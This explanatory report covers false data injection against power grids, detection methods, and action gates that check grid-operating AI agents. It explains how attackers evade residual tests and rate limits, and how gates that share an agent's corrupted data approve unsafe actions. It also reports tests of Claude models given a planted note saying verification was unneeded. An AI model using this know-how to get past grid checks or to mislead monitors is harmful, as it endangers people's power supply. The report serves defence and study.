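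The transmission operator saw no effect on the stability of the Polish grid. CERT Polska says even losing all 30 farms would not have affected stability at the time. At the farms, CERT Polska reported broken controllers and lost communication, not falsified measurements.

The readings were missing, not false, but that could still mislead an agent. Software that kept using the last values it had received from 30 farms would be relying on outdated data, much like the frozen readings in the three-bus grid. However, it is far easier to notice that 30 sites have suddenly stopped reporting than to notice plausible false numbers.

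CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes another attack from the same month, on a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 residents. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, which interrupted the combined production of heat and power. Staff restored operation quickly, and customers kept their heating.

In July 2026 a small British power plant was offline for four days after an attack that news reports linked to Iran. The outage had no noticeable effect on the country's supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* quotes a government source who called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". Officials had not said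 how the attack worked, so it is unknown whether false readings played any part. The United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, according to McDonnell's *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026).

This record doesn't support the claim that false data alone can bring down a large grid, but it doesn't refute it either. Attackers who can open breakers or destroy controllers have little need for a more complicated method, and investigators may find subtly falsified data harder to detect than a wiped controller.

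### A $100 billion attack

The gap between past cyberattacks on power grids and a national catastrophe depends on how catastrophe is defined. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimates that an AI-enabled attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

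A rough calculation from the 2015 attack supports this. If each of the 225,000 Ukrainian customers represented two or three people, three hours without power comes to about 1.7 million person-hours. A week without power for 100 million people comes to 16.8 billion person-hours, about 10,000 times as much.

GovAI considers two ways to reach that level: physically damaging critical equipment, and starting a cascading blackout and then keeping the power off. It finds that the main obstacle is the operational difficulty of combining many different capabilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical skill. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside open conflict.

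By this reasoning, one successful falsification would be far from enough to keep 100 million people without electricity for a week. It might help start a cascade, but operators would begin restoring power as soon as the cascade stopped. In 2003, even the worst-affected parts of the United States had power back after about four days. A week-long outage on that scale would require obstructing restoration in many places at once.

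AI agents could make a coordinated attack easier if one agent controlled equipment at many sites, since a single false input might then replace many separate intrusions. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a US research laboratory, argues that the spread of small generators and batteries multiplies the targets an attacker would have to disrupt, but this advantage depends on the sites being controlled separately. If one aggregator's agent controlled thirty solar farms, an attacker might face closer to one target than thirty.

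GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards against this threat, because AI that let less skilled attackers carry it out would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields as well. It suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage, which appear qualitatively easier, may be a more useful threshold. The upper estimate of what the 2003 blackout cost the United States is also $10 billion.

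## Detecting false data

Residual tests miss false readings that agree with one another, so the other defences are designed to make that agreement harder to achieve. Some prevent an attacker from altering readings, some change information the attacker needs, and some check for traces that even consistent false data leaves.

### The link and the first checks

Authentication protects a reading on its way to the control centre. The sending device uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the control centre repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed the reading, the codes differ and the software rejects the message. Including a time or a counter in the message lets the software also reject old readings that an attacker resends.

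A valid authentication code proves which device sent a reading, but not that the reading is correct. A meter that is faulty or controlled by an attacker will send false readings with valid codes. Adding authentication to old equipment is also expensive. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) lists tamper-proof and encryption-capable hardware among the defences with high capital costs. Customers' devices may have even less protection. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many small generators and batteries fall outside NERC's cybersecurity standards.

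Software can check each incoming reading against fixed limits. A range limit rejects impossible values, such as 5,000 MW on a line rated at 120 MW. A rate-of-change limit compares each reading with the previous one. Suppose the software lets a line flow in the three-bus grid change by up to 5 MW between scans four seconds apart. A sudden drop from 110 to 90 MW would fail the check, but an attacker who lowered the reading by 5 MW per scan could reach 90 MW in 16 seconds without failing it.

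A tighter limit would slow the attacker further, but it would also reject real events, because flows jump when a line disconnects. In simulations by Haider, Mali and colleagues (*ROAM*, 2026), the state of the grid changed by at most about 0.8% between successive frames of phasor data in normal operation, and by up to 3.1% after the loss of a component. A limit loose enough to accept a real outage would therefore let an attacker fake changes between frames about four times as large as the largest in normal operation.

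A reading that never changes is suspicious, because a working meter always has a little random error. A simple check for this could have raised an alarm in 2003, when FirstEnergy's paper charts were drawing flat lines.

Forecasts can expose large falsifications. If the forecast for bus 2 is 30 MW with a standard error of 3 MW, a reading of 90 MW is 20 standard errors away. A reading of 36 MW is two standard errors away, and a sound forecasting method would miss by at least that much about once in 20 readings. Nearby meters give a more precise comparison. If a substation's meter shows 90 MW but the meters on the lines it supplies add up to 31 MW, at least one of the meters is wrong. This comparison fails if the attacker has falsified all of those readings to match.

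### Protected meters

In the three-bus grid, an attacker who falsified every reading except the generator's could hide the real flows and leave J, the chi-square value, at zero. If the load meter at bus 3 were protected, it would still read 150 MW. With the other four false readings unchanged, J would rise to about 450, above the alarm threshold of 13.3.

After the alarm, the standard routine would remove the reading with the largest normalised residual. That reading comes from the load meter at bus 3, which the attacker has not tampered with. Its residual is 21.2, compared with 10.6 for the generator and for the load at bus 2, and 8.2 or less for the three lines. The remaining five readings would then agree perfectly, J would return to zero, and the operator would see the attacker's version of the grid along with a report that the meter at bus 3 was faulty.

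The software therefore has to know which meters are protected and never remove them. The generator's reading gives x₂ + x₃ = 180, and the load at bus 3 gives 2x₃ − x₂ = 150. Solving these equations gives the true state, x₂ = 70 and x₃ = 110, from which an operator could calculate every flow.

One protected meter would not be enough against an attacker who also controlled the generator's meter. That attacker could report 150 MW of generation, no load at bus 2 and 150 MW at bus 3, with matching line flows. The readings would be consistent, but the estimate for line 1–3 would be 10 MW too low. To rule out every hidden falsification in the linear model, an operator has to protect a set of meters that can determine the whole state, which takes at least as many meters as there are unknowns. For the 300-bus grid that Liu, Ning and Reiter studied, this means at least 299 of its 1,122 meters. A utility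 that cannot afford to protect that many could start with the meters around its most important lines.

A separate channel gives some of the same benefit without new hardware at every meter. The smart meters in Xia's tests are an example.

### Phasor measurements and their clocks

Phasor measurement units, which synchronize their clocks by satellite, measure voltage angles directly, whereas the estimator has to calculate them from SCADA readings. In the three-bus grid, units at buses 1 and 3 would measure an angle difference of 110, while the false SCADA readings lead to an estimate of 90. A third unit at bus 2 would give the operator the complete state without any SCADA data.

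This depends on accurate clocks, because an angle compares two waves at the same instant. At 60 hertz, the wave goes through 21,600 degrees each second, so a clock error of 46 microseconds shifts an angle by one degree. If a one-degree difference drove 20 MW along line 1–3, that clock error at bus 3 would change the apparent flow by 20 MW, as much as the attacker's falsification did. The instrument would measure the voltage correctly but attach the wrong time to it. Authentication would not help, because the genuine device would be sending the false time. A utility can reduce the risk with a backup clock that does not use satellites and an alarm for when it disagrees with the main clock.

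Attackers could also alter phasor data in transit. Haider and colleagues describe how the data pass through a concentrator, a computer that lines up measurements from many units by time before sending them on. An intruder there could access many readings at once.

### Moving-target defence

An attacker needs to know how the readings relate to one another, so the operator can defend the grid by changing those relations. Researchers call this moving-target defence.

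1. The attacker learns the relations between readings and prepares false data that fit them.
2. The operator adjusts devices on some of the lines, which slightly changes the lines' reactance.
3. Power redistributes itself, and the operator updates the estimator's model.
4. The attacker's false data still fit the old model but not the new one, so the residual grows.
5. The operator changes the settings again before the attacker can learn the new ones.

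If the operator raises the reactance of line 1–3 by 20%, the real flows become 77, 103 and 47 MW. The flows on lines 1–2 and 2–3 used to add up to the flow on line 1–3, but now they must add up to 1.2 times that flow. If an attacker keeps sending 90, 90 and 0 MW, the reported flows on lines 1–2 and 2–3 add up to 90 MW instead of the required 108, and J rises to about 24. With a change of only 10%, J would be about 6 and the alarm would not go off.

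The defence is weaker against an attacker who adds the old false amounts to live readings, because the live readings already reflect the change. The line readings would then be 97, 83 and 7 MW, which break the new rule by only 4 MW and give a J of about 1. The operator would have to raise the reactance by more than 80% to set off the alarm.

Large changes cost money because they move the grid away from its cheapest operating point. Chen and colleagues measured this on a 14-bus grid with adjustable devices on 7 of its 20 lines. Their attacker had to pass the residual test and also evade a neural network that the operator had trained to detect false data. It evaded the network by adding further small changes to the readings. False data altered in this way are called adversarial.

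In one of their defences, the researchers replaced the single network with a pool of ten. They made random changes to copies of a base network, retrained each copy on different examples, and combined their outputs by vote. They gave some copies extra training on adversarial data and proposed replacing the whole pool at intervals.

| Defence on the 14-bus grid | Adversarial false data caught | Extra generation cost |
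|---|---|---|
| Small reactance changes alone | 9% | 0.1% |
| Pool of ten networks alone | 94.2% | None |
| Large reactance changes alone | Over 99% | 1.6% |
| Small reactance changes and the pool | Over 99% | 0.1% |

For a grid that spends $1 billion a year on generation, 1.6% would be $16 million and 0.1% would be $1 million. These costs exclude the devices, which Chen and colleagues assume are already on the lines. Combining the two methods also cut training time from 64 minutes to 26.

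These results depend on keeping the new grid settings and the pool secret from the attacker, who knew the original settings and the base network. When Chen and colleagues tested four common ways of hardening a single network, they let the attacker know its current settings, and all four caught nothing. The 0% and 94.2% results are therefore not directly comparable. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that changing the reactance settings every few hours would keep an attacker's knowledge out of date, but a source inside the control centre could give an attacker the new settings right away.

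### Relabelled sensors and secret signals

ROAM, the reinforcement-learning version from October 2026, changes the labels on phasor data rather than altering the lines. The concentrator swaps the sensors' identities before sending the readings, and the control centre restores them. An attacker who tries to alter the reading from one bus may alter another bus's reading instead. Carefully matched false values then become unrelated errors, which residual tests are good at catching.

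Every three seconds, a learned policy decides how many sensors to relabel, which ones, and how the control centre should restore the order. The control centre can use a shared secret number, which takes less than 2 milliseconds. It can also predict what each sensor should read and match the arriving values to the predictions, which takes about 90 milliseconds but doesn't require a secret.

Haider and colleagues report that, on simulated grids with 14, 57 and 118 buses, the system detected about 93% of the altered readings, and fewer than 3% of attacks both reached their targets and escaped detection. When the attacker was a second learned program that could see the defender's latest choices, those figures changed little, but the estimate became less accurate. On the 57-bus grid, the error at the targeted sensors rose from 32% to 58%, which suggests that detecting an attack is easier than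 recovering the correct values.

On a hardware testbed with 18 simulated phasor units and one real one, detection reached 83.2%. After each reshuffle, the control centre took an average of 78 milliseconds to start processing data under the new labels.

Relabelling can make detection worse if an attacker steals the secret. When a fifth of the sensors were relabelled and the attacker had the secret, 46% of attacks succeeded unnoticed, compared with 31% without relabelling. Relabelling at the concentrator also cannot help with a reading falsified between the sensor and the concentrator, because the control centre will restore that reading to its original place. The method also needs a secure channel for the secret. A utility that has one might do better to use it to authenticate the readings, but the study does not test this alternative.

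Algikar and colleagues describe a related defence for a virtual power plant, a fleet of small devices that one company runs together. The company makes small, secret changes to the power of some devices and checks whether the voltage at others responds as expected:

ΔV ≈ x_p·ΔP + x_q·ΔQ + e

ΔP and ΔQ are the changes in active and reactive power, x_p and x_q measure how strongly voltage responds to each, and e is the voltage change from all other causes. Suppose a battery's output drops by 5 kW and past trials show that a neighbouring inverter's voltage should fall by 0.1%. If the reported voltage does not change, the reading may be old or fabricated. The company estimates x_p and x_q from its own trials, so it does not need the utility's map of the network, which it often cannot get.

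The response to the signal has to stand out from ordinary changes in load, but larger signals disturb customers more. The method was tested on simulated 13-bus and 123-bus networks. It could be particularly useful against a complete set of frozen readings, which residual tests miss.

### Learned detectors

A learned detector is a program trained to separate normal readings from false ones. Some designs learn from labelled examples of both. Others train only on normal data, learn to reproduce it, and raise an alarm when they reproduce a new set of readings badly.

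Detectors are trained almost entirely on synthetic examples. Razzaque and Hira explain that real attacks are rare and concealed, and that utilities treat recordings from their grids as commercially sensitive. Chen and colleagues trained their base network on 5,000 normal and 5,000 false sets of readings from a simulator. They set each load at random between 80% and 120% of its standard value and argued that real load patterns would give similar results.

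That argument is doubtful. Real loads rise and fall together with the weather and the time of day, lines go out for maintenance, and meters drift. A detector trained without these conditions may flag them as attacks. It may also have learned to recognise the method used to generate its false examples, and a real attacker may use a different one. Chen and colleagues list tests on large real grids, with outliers and communication delays, as future work.

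Liu and colleagues show that detectors can do badly on unfamiliar attacks. They trained three types of detector on false data of the kind that Liu, Ning and Reiter described in 2009, then tested them on readings from three generative models. They measured performance with F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a score between 0 and 1. The detectors scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on familiar attacks. On the new ones, a neural network scored zero every time, and the best of the three types scored between 0.52 and 0.69.

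Detection rates also depend on the test grid. Razzaque and Hira tested a detector trained only on normal data against 20 generative models. The detector caught all of their false data on a 30-bus grid. On a 14-bus grid with the full AC equations, it missed between 24% and 94%, depending on the generator. On the simpler linear version of the 14-bus grid, at least 86.6% of every generator's output passed the residual test, but the trained detector caught nearly all of it.

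Mistakes in preparing data can distort results too. Razzaque and Hira trace some of the high attack success rates in earlier work to the use of different units for clean and false readings, which made their scales differ by a factor of more than 1,600. Their own data also came from simulators.

### Readings with too little noise

Machine-generated readings can look suspicious because they contain too little random error. A generative model learns the patterns that repeat in past data, but it cannot predict each meter's random error and tends to leave it out. The false readings then fit the grid's equations better than real ones do.

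The usual chi-square test misses machine-generated readings with a low J because it raises an alarm only when J is too high. Liu and colleagues added a lower threshold. On their 14-bus grid, the median J was 40 for normal readings and between 2 and 10 for machine-generated ones. On the 118-bus grid, it was 355 for normal readings and between 8 and 16 for machine-generated ones. The two-sided test caught 89% to 99% of the false data, while the usual test caught at most 5%. Both had false-alarm rates of about 4%.

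The same effect appears in the three-bus grid. With ordinary meter error, J falls below 0.48 in only 2.5% of scans. If an attacker sent exactly 90, 90, 0, 90 and 90 MW on every scan, the only random error would come from the generator's meter, and J would fall below 0.48 in about two-thirds of scans.

The test cannot catch an attacker who adds consistent false amounts to live readings, because that leaves J unchanged. Liu and colleagues did not test attackers who put realistic noise back into the data. Detection fell to between 70% and 88% when meter errors in the simulation were correlated or did not follow the usual statistical distribution. The lower threshold is still worth adding because it uses a number the estimator already calculates and takes less than a microsecond to check.

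### How a small error rate becomes many false alarms

Even with a false-alarm rate of 4%, nearly all alarms can be false, because a control centre runs its checks very often and attacks are rare. For example, a test that runs on every four-second scan runs 21,600 times a day. If the grid suffers one hour-long attack a year and the test catches 99% of the affected scans, it will raise about 890 true alarms that year and about 315,000 false ones.

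| In one year | Scans | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| During the attack | 900 | 891 |
| Normal operation | 7,883,100 | 315,324 |

Only about one alarm in 355 would be real, and staff would face some 860 false alarms a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce these to about 22 a day, but nine out of ten alarms would still be false. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If p is the share of scans under attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

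pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When false sensor data is very rare, a detector's false-alarm rate matters far more than its detection rate. A detector that catches 90% of false readings with very few false alarms may be more useful than one that catches 99% with many.

Requiring several alarms in a row would help. Waiting for five would add a delay of about 20 seconds, and five false alarms in a row would happen by chance less than once a year if they were independent. In practice they are not, because a wrong switch record or a miscalibrated meter can set off the alarm on every scan until someone corrects it.

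### Which methods utilities use

Control centres routinely use limit checks, comparisons between meters and residual tests, which engineers adopted to deal with faulty equipment long before the term "false data injection" existed. Phasor measurement units are also in service, though some grids, such as Spain's and Portugal's in 2025, have had too few. Authentication and protected meters use established technology, and the main obstacle is the cost of adding them to old equipment.

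In the studies described here, five methods are still at the research stage: changing reactance to expose attackers, relabelling sensors, secret power signals, learned detectors and the test for missing noise. ROAM's hardware testbed is the closest any of them comes to a working grid. A utility deciding what to buy first has more reason to protect a few important meters than to install a detector whose 99% result comes from a simulator.

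### What an agent should do with a doubtful reading

A detector is useful only if the agent's response to an alarm is safe. The agent can switch to other data, hold its last safe setting, or hand the decision to a person. The best choice depends on how long the decision can safely be delayed.

An estimator can fall back on other readings when they still determine the state. In the three-bus grid, the protected load meter and the generator's meter would be enough. When ROAM cannot recover a usable set of readings, it blends them with predicted values and gives the predictions more weight as the number of suspect sensors grows. This keeps the estimator running, but the result can look like a measured state when much of it is a forecast. Labels should show an agent which values are predictions, and the agent should leave larger margins when it uses them.

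Holding the last setting suits work that can wait. If an agent doubts the readings behind a maintenance request, refusing to switch off the line delays the crew. Holding is riskier when conditions are changing. Suppose line 2–3 is out and the agent has set the small generator at bus 3 to 30 MW, which keeps line 1–3 at its 120 MW limit. If the agent holds that setting while the load at bus 3 grows from 150 to 170 MW, line 1–3 will carry 140 MW. A hold therefore needs a time limit and some spare capacity.

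When the time limit runs out, or no trustworthy data remain, the agent should hand control to the operator. The operator needs to know which readings are in doubt, since when, and what setting the agent is holding. FirstEnergy's operators had no such warning when their alarms failed in 2003. But if the agent handed over control at every brief alarm, it would send operators hundreds of requests a day, and they would soon stop reading them.

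Attackers could also set off the alarms on purpose. An attacker who cannot produce consistent false data can still send inconsistent data and force the agent into its fallback when they choose. If the fallback disconnected a fleet of batteries, for example, the attacker could disconnect them this way. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback as carefully as any other action, including at peak demand and with a line already out of service.

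## Checking an agent's action before it is carried out

Some false data will evade detection, so a utility also needs to check the actions the agent proposes. An action gate is a program outside the agent that releases a proposed action, rejects it or passes it to a person. In simulations, gates have stopped nearly every unsafe action when their data and grid model were correct. When an attacker falsified the data, a gate of the usual design approved almost all unsafe actions.

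### How an action gate works

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a gate for language-model agents that works in four steps.

1. The agent submits a typed command, meaning one from a short fixed list with set fields. The list has four entries: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the load at a bus, or do nothing.
2. The gate checks that the named equipment exists and that the numbers are in range.
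3. It tries the command on a network twin, a computer model of the grid that holds the current estimate, and recalculates the flows.
4. It compares the result with limits on line flows, generator output and load shedding (disconnecting customers on purpose), and checks that no part of the grid has lost its connection.

If every limit holds, the gate sends the command on to the control system. Otherwise the gate blocks the command, and an operator receives a list of the limits it would have broken. The gate also logs each decision with its reasons and links the entries so that later tampering can be detected.

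In the three-bus grid, suppose the readings are correct and an agent asks to open line 2–3. The command is well formed, but the twin shows that line 1–3 would then carry 150 MW, above its 120 MW rating, so the gate rejects the command. The Greek control-room prototype would have missed this, because it automatically checks only a command's form and whether an operator has approved it.

Those simpler checks still matter, because a gate can't stop an agent that has another route to the equipment. Mylonas and colleagues report that the prototype's rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models. When they removed the layer that enforces the rules, the same model carried out all 45 actions that needed approval, without getting approval for any of them.

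Substations have long used a simpler safeguard called an interlock, which blocks a specific operation under fixed conditions. For example, it can prevent a line from being earthed while it is still live. An interlock needs only a few local signals, whereas a gate with a network twin depends on readings from the whole grid.

Reinforcement-learning researchers use a similar check called a runtime shield. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its rating, the shield replaces the action with a do-nothing action.

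Rejecting an agent's action can be unsafe. If a line is at 130% of its rating and an agent proposes a change that would bring it down to 105%, a gate that requires every limit to be met would reject the change and leave the line at 130%. One solution is to repair the action instead. Bahi and Masrur describe a verifier that searches for the smallest change to an unsafe action that would keep voltage within limits. In their worst case, the repair brought voltage down from 6.7% to 4.3% above nominal. They also found that simpler detectors with the same repair step did nearly as well.

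### TwinGridShield's results

Rafy tested the gate on a simulated 14-bus grid. To simulate a compromised agent, Rafy used a random command generator set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time. In 500 attacked trials, it proposed 421 unsafe actions. Checking only the form of the commands stopped none of them. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the accompanying text stopped 211, and the gate stopped all 421.

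That perfect score is only a check of the code, because Rafy used the same grid model, readings and line ratings to label the actions as safe or unsafe and to decide which to release. The labels and decisions could differ only if the program had a bug. As Rafy acknowledges, the result confirms that the gate follows its own rule.

A second test made the gate's information wrong. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the gate then accepted.

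| Size of error | Loads differ from the readings by up to this much | True line ratings are this much below the model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The load errors were random, too high at some buses and too low at others, so their effects on the power flows partly cancelled out. The rating errors all overstated how much power the lines could carry. An attacker would not choose load errors at random, so the 5.63% does not estimate the effect of deliberately false data.

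Wrong ratings are a realistic problem. In 2003, FirstEnergy's neighbours used an emergency rating for the Sammis–Star line that was 18% lower than FirstEnergy's own. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Releases Facility Ratings Best Practices Report* lists four recurring obstacles to accurate ratings, including poor management of equipment data and of changes to equipment. In *2024 Risk Elements*, an article from the regional reliability body Texas RE, Penney warns that inaccurate ratings can cause unplanned outages.

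A safety margin can cover an error of known size. A utility that suspected its ratings were up to 20% too high could have the gate use 80% of each one. This would cover every such error, but the gate would also reject some safe actions on lines with correct ratings.

### When the gate relies on the same false data

If the gate for the three-bus grid receives the same five false readings as the agent, the readings pass the bad-data tests, and the twin, like the agent, predicts that line 1–3 will stay at 90 MW. The gate then releases the command, and the line overloads.

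Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure, an unsafe approval caused by the agent and its checker relying on the same corrupted data. Both programs calculated correctly, but the second added no new evidence. A more accurate twin, or a second gate from another supplier, would have given the same answer. Xia points out that the older designs behind these gates, including runtime shields, assume that the checker has access to the true condition of the grid.

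One independent measurement would have been enough to prevent the mistake. Once line 2–3 is open, line 1–3 has to carry all the power bus 3 draws. If smart-meter readings at bus 3 total 150 MW, the gate can compare that total with the line's 120 MW rating without identifying which of the other readings are false.

### A gate with independent readings

In November 2026 Xia applied this idea to solar installations' requests to export more power, using the simulated 123-bus network from the tests of Claude models.

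1. It runs the usual twin check and bad-data tests, and rejects the request if either fails.
2. It reads four smart meters at the places where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise.
3. It adds the predicted rise to each reading, and rejects the request if any total exceeds the limit.
4. It releases a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compares the actual voltage rise with the predicted one.

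Any rejection goes to a human operator along with the check that failed.

Suppose false data makes the highest voltage look 3.5% above nominal, and the twin predicts that a request will add 1.3%. The total of 4.8% is below the 5% limit, so an ordinary gate approves the request. A smart meter at the same place reads 4.1%. Adding 1.3% to that gives 5.4%, so the new gate rejects the request.

Xia compared several gates on 1,654 requests, all close to the limit. Each gate in the table also runs the twin check and the bad-data tests. The attacker controlled all the solar data but not the smart meters.

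| What the gate adds | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase label | Safe requests rejected, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| A 0.5% voltage margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| A 1% voltage margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| New readings from the solar units, compared with the estimate | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Smart-meter readings, compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
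| Smart-meter readings plus the predicted rise | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
| A trial step alone | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Smart-meter readings plus the predicted rise, then a trial step | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

The full gate let through 3.1% of unsafe requests under false data, and none of those broke the limit by more than 0.5%. Its main drawback is that it rejected 22% of safe requests. Most safe requests on a real network would be rejected less often, because every safe request in the test would have brought voltage to within 1% of the limit. Without the trial step, the gate rejected 56% of safe requests that would have left voltage within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that would have left it between 0.75% and 1% below.

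Margins block more safe actions because they lower the limit for every request, whether or not the data are false. An attacker who knows the margin can also keep a request just within the lowered limit. The 100% figure is partly a result of the test, because all the safe requests were within 1% of the limit and a 1% margin had to reject them. But the same problem appears in the three-bus grid. The gate would have to lower the limit on line 1–3 from 120 MW to below 90 MW to catch the false readings, which would block many safe actions. The attacker could then report a lower load at bus 3 to get past the new limit.

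New readings from the solar units barely helped, because the attacker falsified those as well. Comparing smart meter readings with the estimate helped only somewhat, because the attacker needs to shift the estimate at just a few places, by an amount that could pass for ordinary meter error.

Putting the four smart-meter readings into the state estimator with the other data worked much less well than checking the request against them directly. With both methods tuned to the same rate of false rejections, the direct check approved 8% of unsafe requests under false data and the estimator approved 32%. The estimator has to reconcile the four readings with many false ones of similar nominal accuracy, and solar readings have very high leverage. In the median case, the new readings removed only 16% of the attacker's shift in the estimate. In the example above, the estimate would move from 3.5% to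 about 3.6%, and the request would still pass.

Giving all the solar data much less weight closed most of that gap, with 10% of unsafe requests approved, but it requires the utility to decide in advance which data to distrust. The estimator did better than the direct check when the attacker controlled only one aggregator's readings, because enough correct readings remained to contradict them.

The trial step tests whether the twin correctly predicts how the network will respond, so it helped when the records were wrong but did almost nothing against false solar data. Suppose the twin predicts that carrying out half of a request will raise voltage by 0.65%, but the meters show a rise of 1%. The twin is underestimating the effect, perhaps because it places a solar unit on the wrong phase. Any constant error in a meter cancels out because the gate compares two readings from the same meter. Adding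 the trial cut unsafe approvals under wrong phase labels from 28% to 12%.

Larger trials seem to catch more unsafe actions. In a later experiment with wrong phase labels, 44 of the 135 actions that passed a quarter-size trial were unsafe, compared with 1 of the 119 that passed a half-size trial. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the gate uses the smaller trial when voltage is already near the limit. A trial can also cause harm, but in Xia's gate tests, trials broke the voltage limit in only 0.1% of runs with wrong phase labels and never when the data and records were correct.

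When the gate reads more meters, it approves fewer unsafe requests but rejects more safe ones. Under false data, the full gate approved 19% of unsafe requests with one meter and 0.2% with sixteen. Over the same range, rejections of safe requests rose from 11% to 37%, because each extra meter is another chance for ordinary error to push a total over the limit.

Attacks tailored to the gate still got about 20% of unsafe requests through, even after Xia fixed a weakness that earlier attacks had exposed. All these figures come from one simulated network in steady conditions. The gate is also suitable only for requests that can wait for smart-meter readings.

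### Requiring the check or only offering it

The Claude models often read smart meters without being told to, so a utility might wonder whether the gate needs to be compulsory. Xia tested this by giving Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 the complete gate as a tool they could call. In one version, the simulated grid carried out whatever the model submitted. In the other, it carried out an approval only if the gate had passed that exact action. Two scripts served as comparisons. The table shows the number of voltage violations among 164 unsafe requests.

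| Decision-maker | Violations, check optional | Violations, check required | Safe power released, optional | Safe power released, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 12 | 77% | 72% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 14 | 81% | 79% |
| Script that submits only checked actions | 11 | 11 | 77% | 77% |
| Script that never calls the gate | 72 | 0 | 97% | 0% |

Requiring a call to the gate did not reduce violations for either language model, and the small increases could be due to chance. When the call was optional, Haiku made it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them, even though the cases with false data included a note saying that verification was not required. Nearly all the remaining violations came from actions that the gate had wrongly passed, mostly because of phase labels.

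The requirement made a difference only for the script that skipped the check. The language models in the earlier tests had no gate to call, and some of their decisions ended in violations. When Xia ran those decisions through the gate, it removed seven violations, including all three that followed the note, and added none.

With a compulsory gate, the utility does not have to rely on every future model and every prompt leading to a voluntary check. The gate reduced safe power by between 2 and 5 percentage points for the two models, though this difference may be due to chance.

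### What gates miss

The twins in these studies calculate where the grid will settle after an action, but they don't simulate the seconds in between, when generators may swing against one another, relays operate and customers' equipment disconnects. Rafy's model also leaves out voltage, so it could not predict a blackout like Spain's. Malik notes that a shield that checks only one step ahead may miss overloads that develop later.

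Independent readings do not reveal every error in the records. They can show that a line is carrying 110 MW, but not that its true rating is 100 MW when the records say 120 MW. Old data can also go undetected. Bahi and Masrur's verifier missed most messages between agents that were out of date but consistent with one another. A gate can catch some old data by rejecting readings whose time stamps are too old.

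Actions that are safe one at a time can also be dangerous together. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a small example from software operations. An agent can select an unreviewed program, record a review of it, and send live traffic to the selected program. The three actions are safe in that order, but if the agent skips the review, live traffic reaches an unreviewed program. The last command is identical in both cases, so a gate that checks each command without a record of the earlier ones cannot distinguish them.

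The harm can also build up gradually. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that allocates a mobile network's capacity. The agent could pass every check while taking a little capacity from the emergency services at each step, until their service could no longer recover within the required time.

Before Spain's 2025 blackout, human operators tried to calm oscillations in the grid by reconnecting ten 400,000-volt lines, reducing exports to France by cutting solar output in the south, and switching off some reactors (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*). All three measures also raised voltage, but it stayed within the permitted range. A gate that compared each step with that range would probably have approved them all, though this is an inference, since no such gate was in use. Bialek considers the overlooked link between oscillations and voltage the direct cause of the blackout, while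 ENTSO-E's panel treats it as one factor among many.

A gate could catch gradual changes by keeping a running total of them. Suppose voltage is 1% above nominal and three actions within half an hour would each raise it by 1%. All three would pass a 5% limit. If the gate also limited the total rise in any half hour to 2%, it would stop the third action and send it to an operator.

Actions that are each safe alone can also overload a line when separate agents take them at the same time. If a line has 30 MW to spare and two agents each ask to send 20 MW more over it, both requests pass when the gate tests them against the same estimate, but together they overload the line by 10 MW. The gate can prevent this by testing requests one at a time and adding each approved action to the twin before testing the next, but only if every agent goes through the same gate. According to *Securing Agentic AI*,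 current methods for enforcing rules over a sequence of actions cover only a single agent.

### Limits on size and speed

A fixed limit on the action itself does not depend on measurements, so false data cannot weaken it. If an agent may change a group of batteries by no more than 10 MW per command, no reading can make it order a 50 MW jump. RAND's simulations support such limits, since restricting every player to small changes kept the system stable, though it somewhat reduced performance.

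Small actions add up, so a size limit needs a rate limit as well. At one command every four seconds, 10 MW steps could reach 150 MW in a minute. Limits also have to apply to the whole fleet, because thousands of home batteries can each stay within their own limit and still cause a large change together.

The Iberian blackout shows why the speed of output changes matters. ENTSO-E's panel traced some fast voltage changes to generators that had no limit on how quickly they could change output, and ENTSO-E (2026) lists rapid output reductions among the factors behind the blackout. If a solar plant must drop from 100 MW to 40 MW, a limit of 5 MW a minute spreads the change over 12 minutes, which gives voltage controls and operators time to respond.

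The same limit would be a problem if an agent had to remove those 60 MW quickly to relieve an overloaded line. A utility could allow faster changes in an emergency, but false data could then make normal conditions look like an emergency. It would be safer to allow the faster rate only when an independent measurement, such as one taken at the line itself, confirms the overload.

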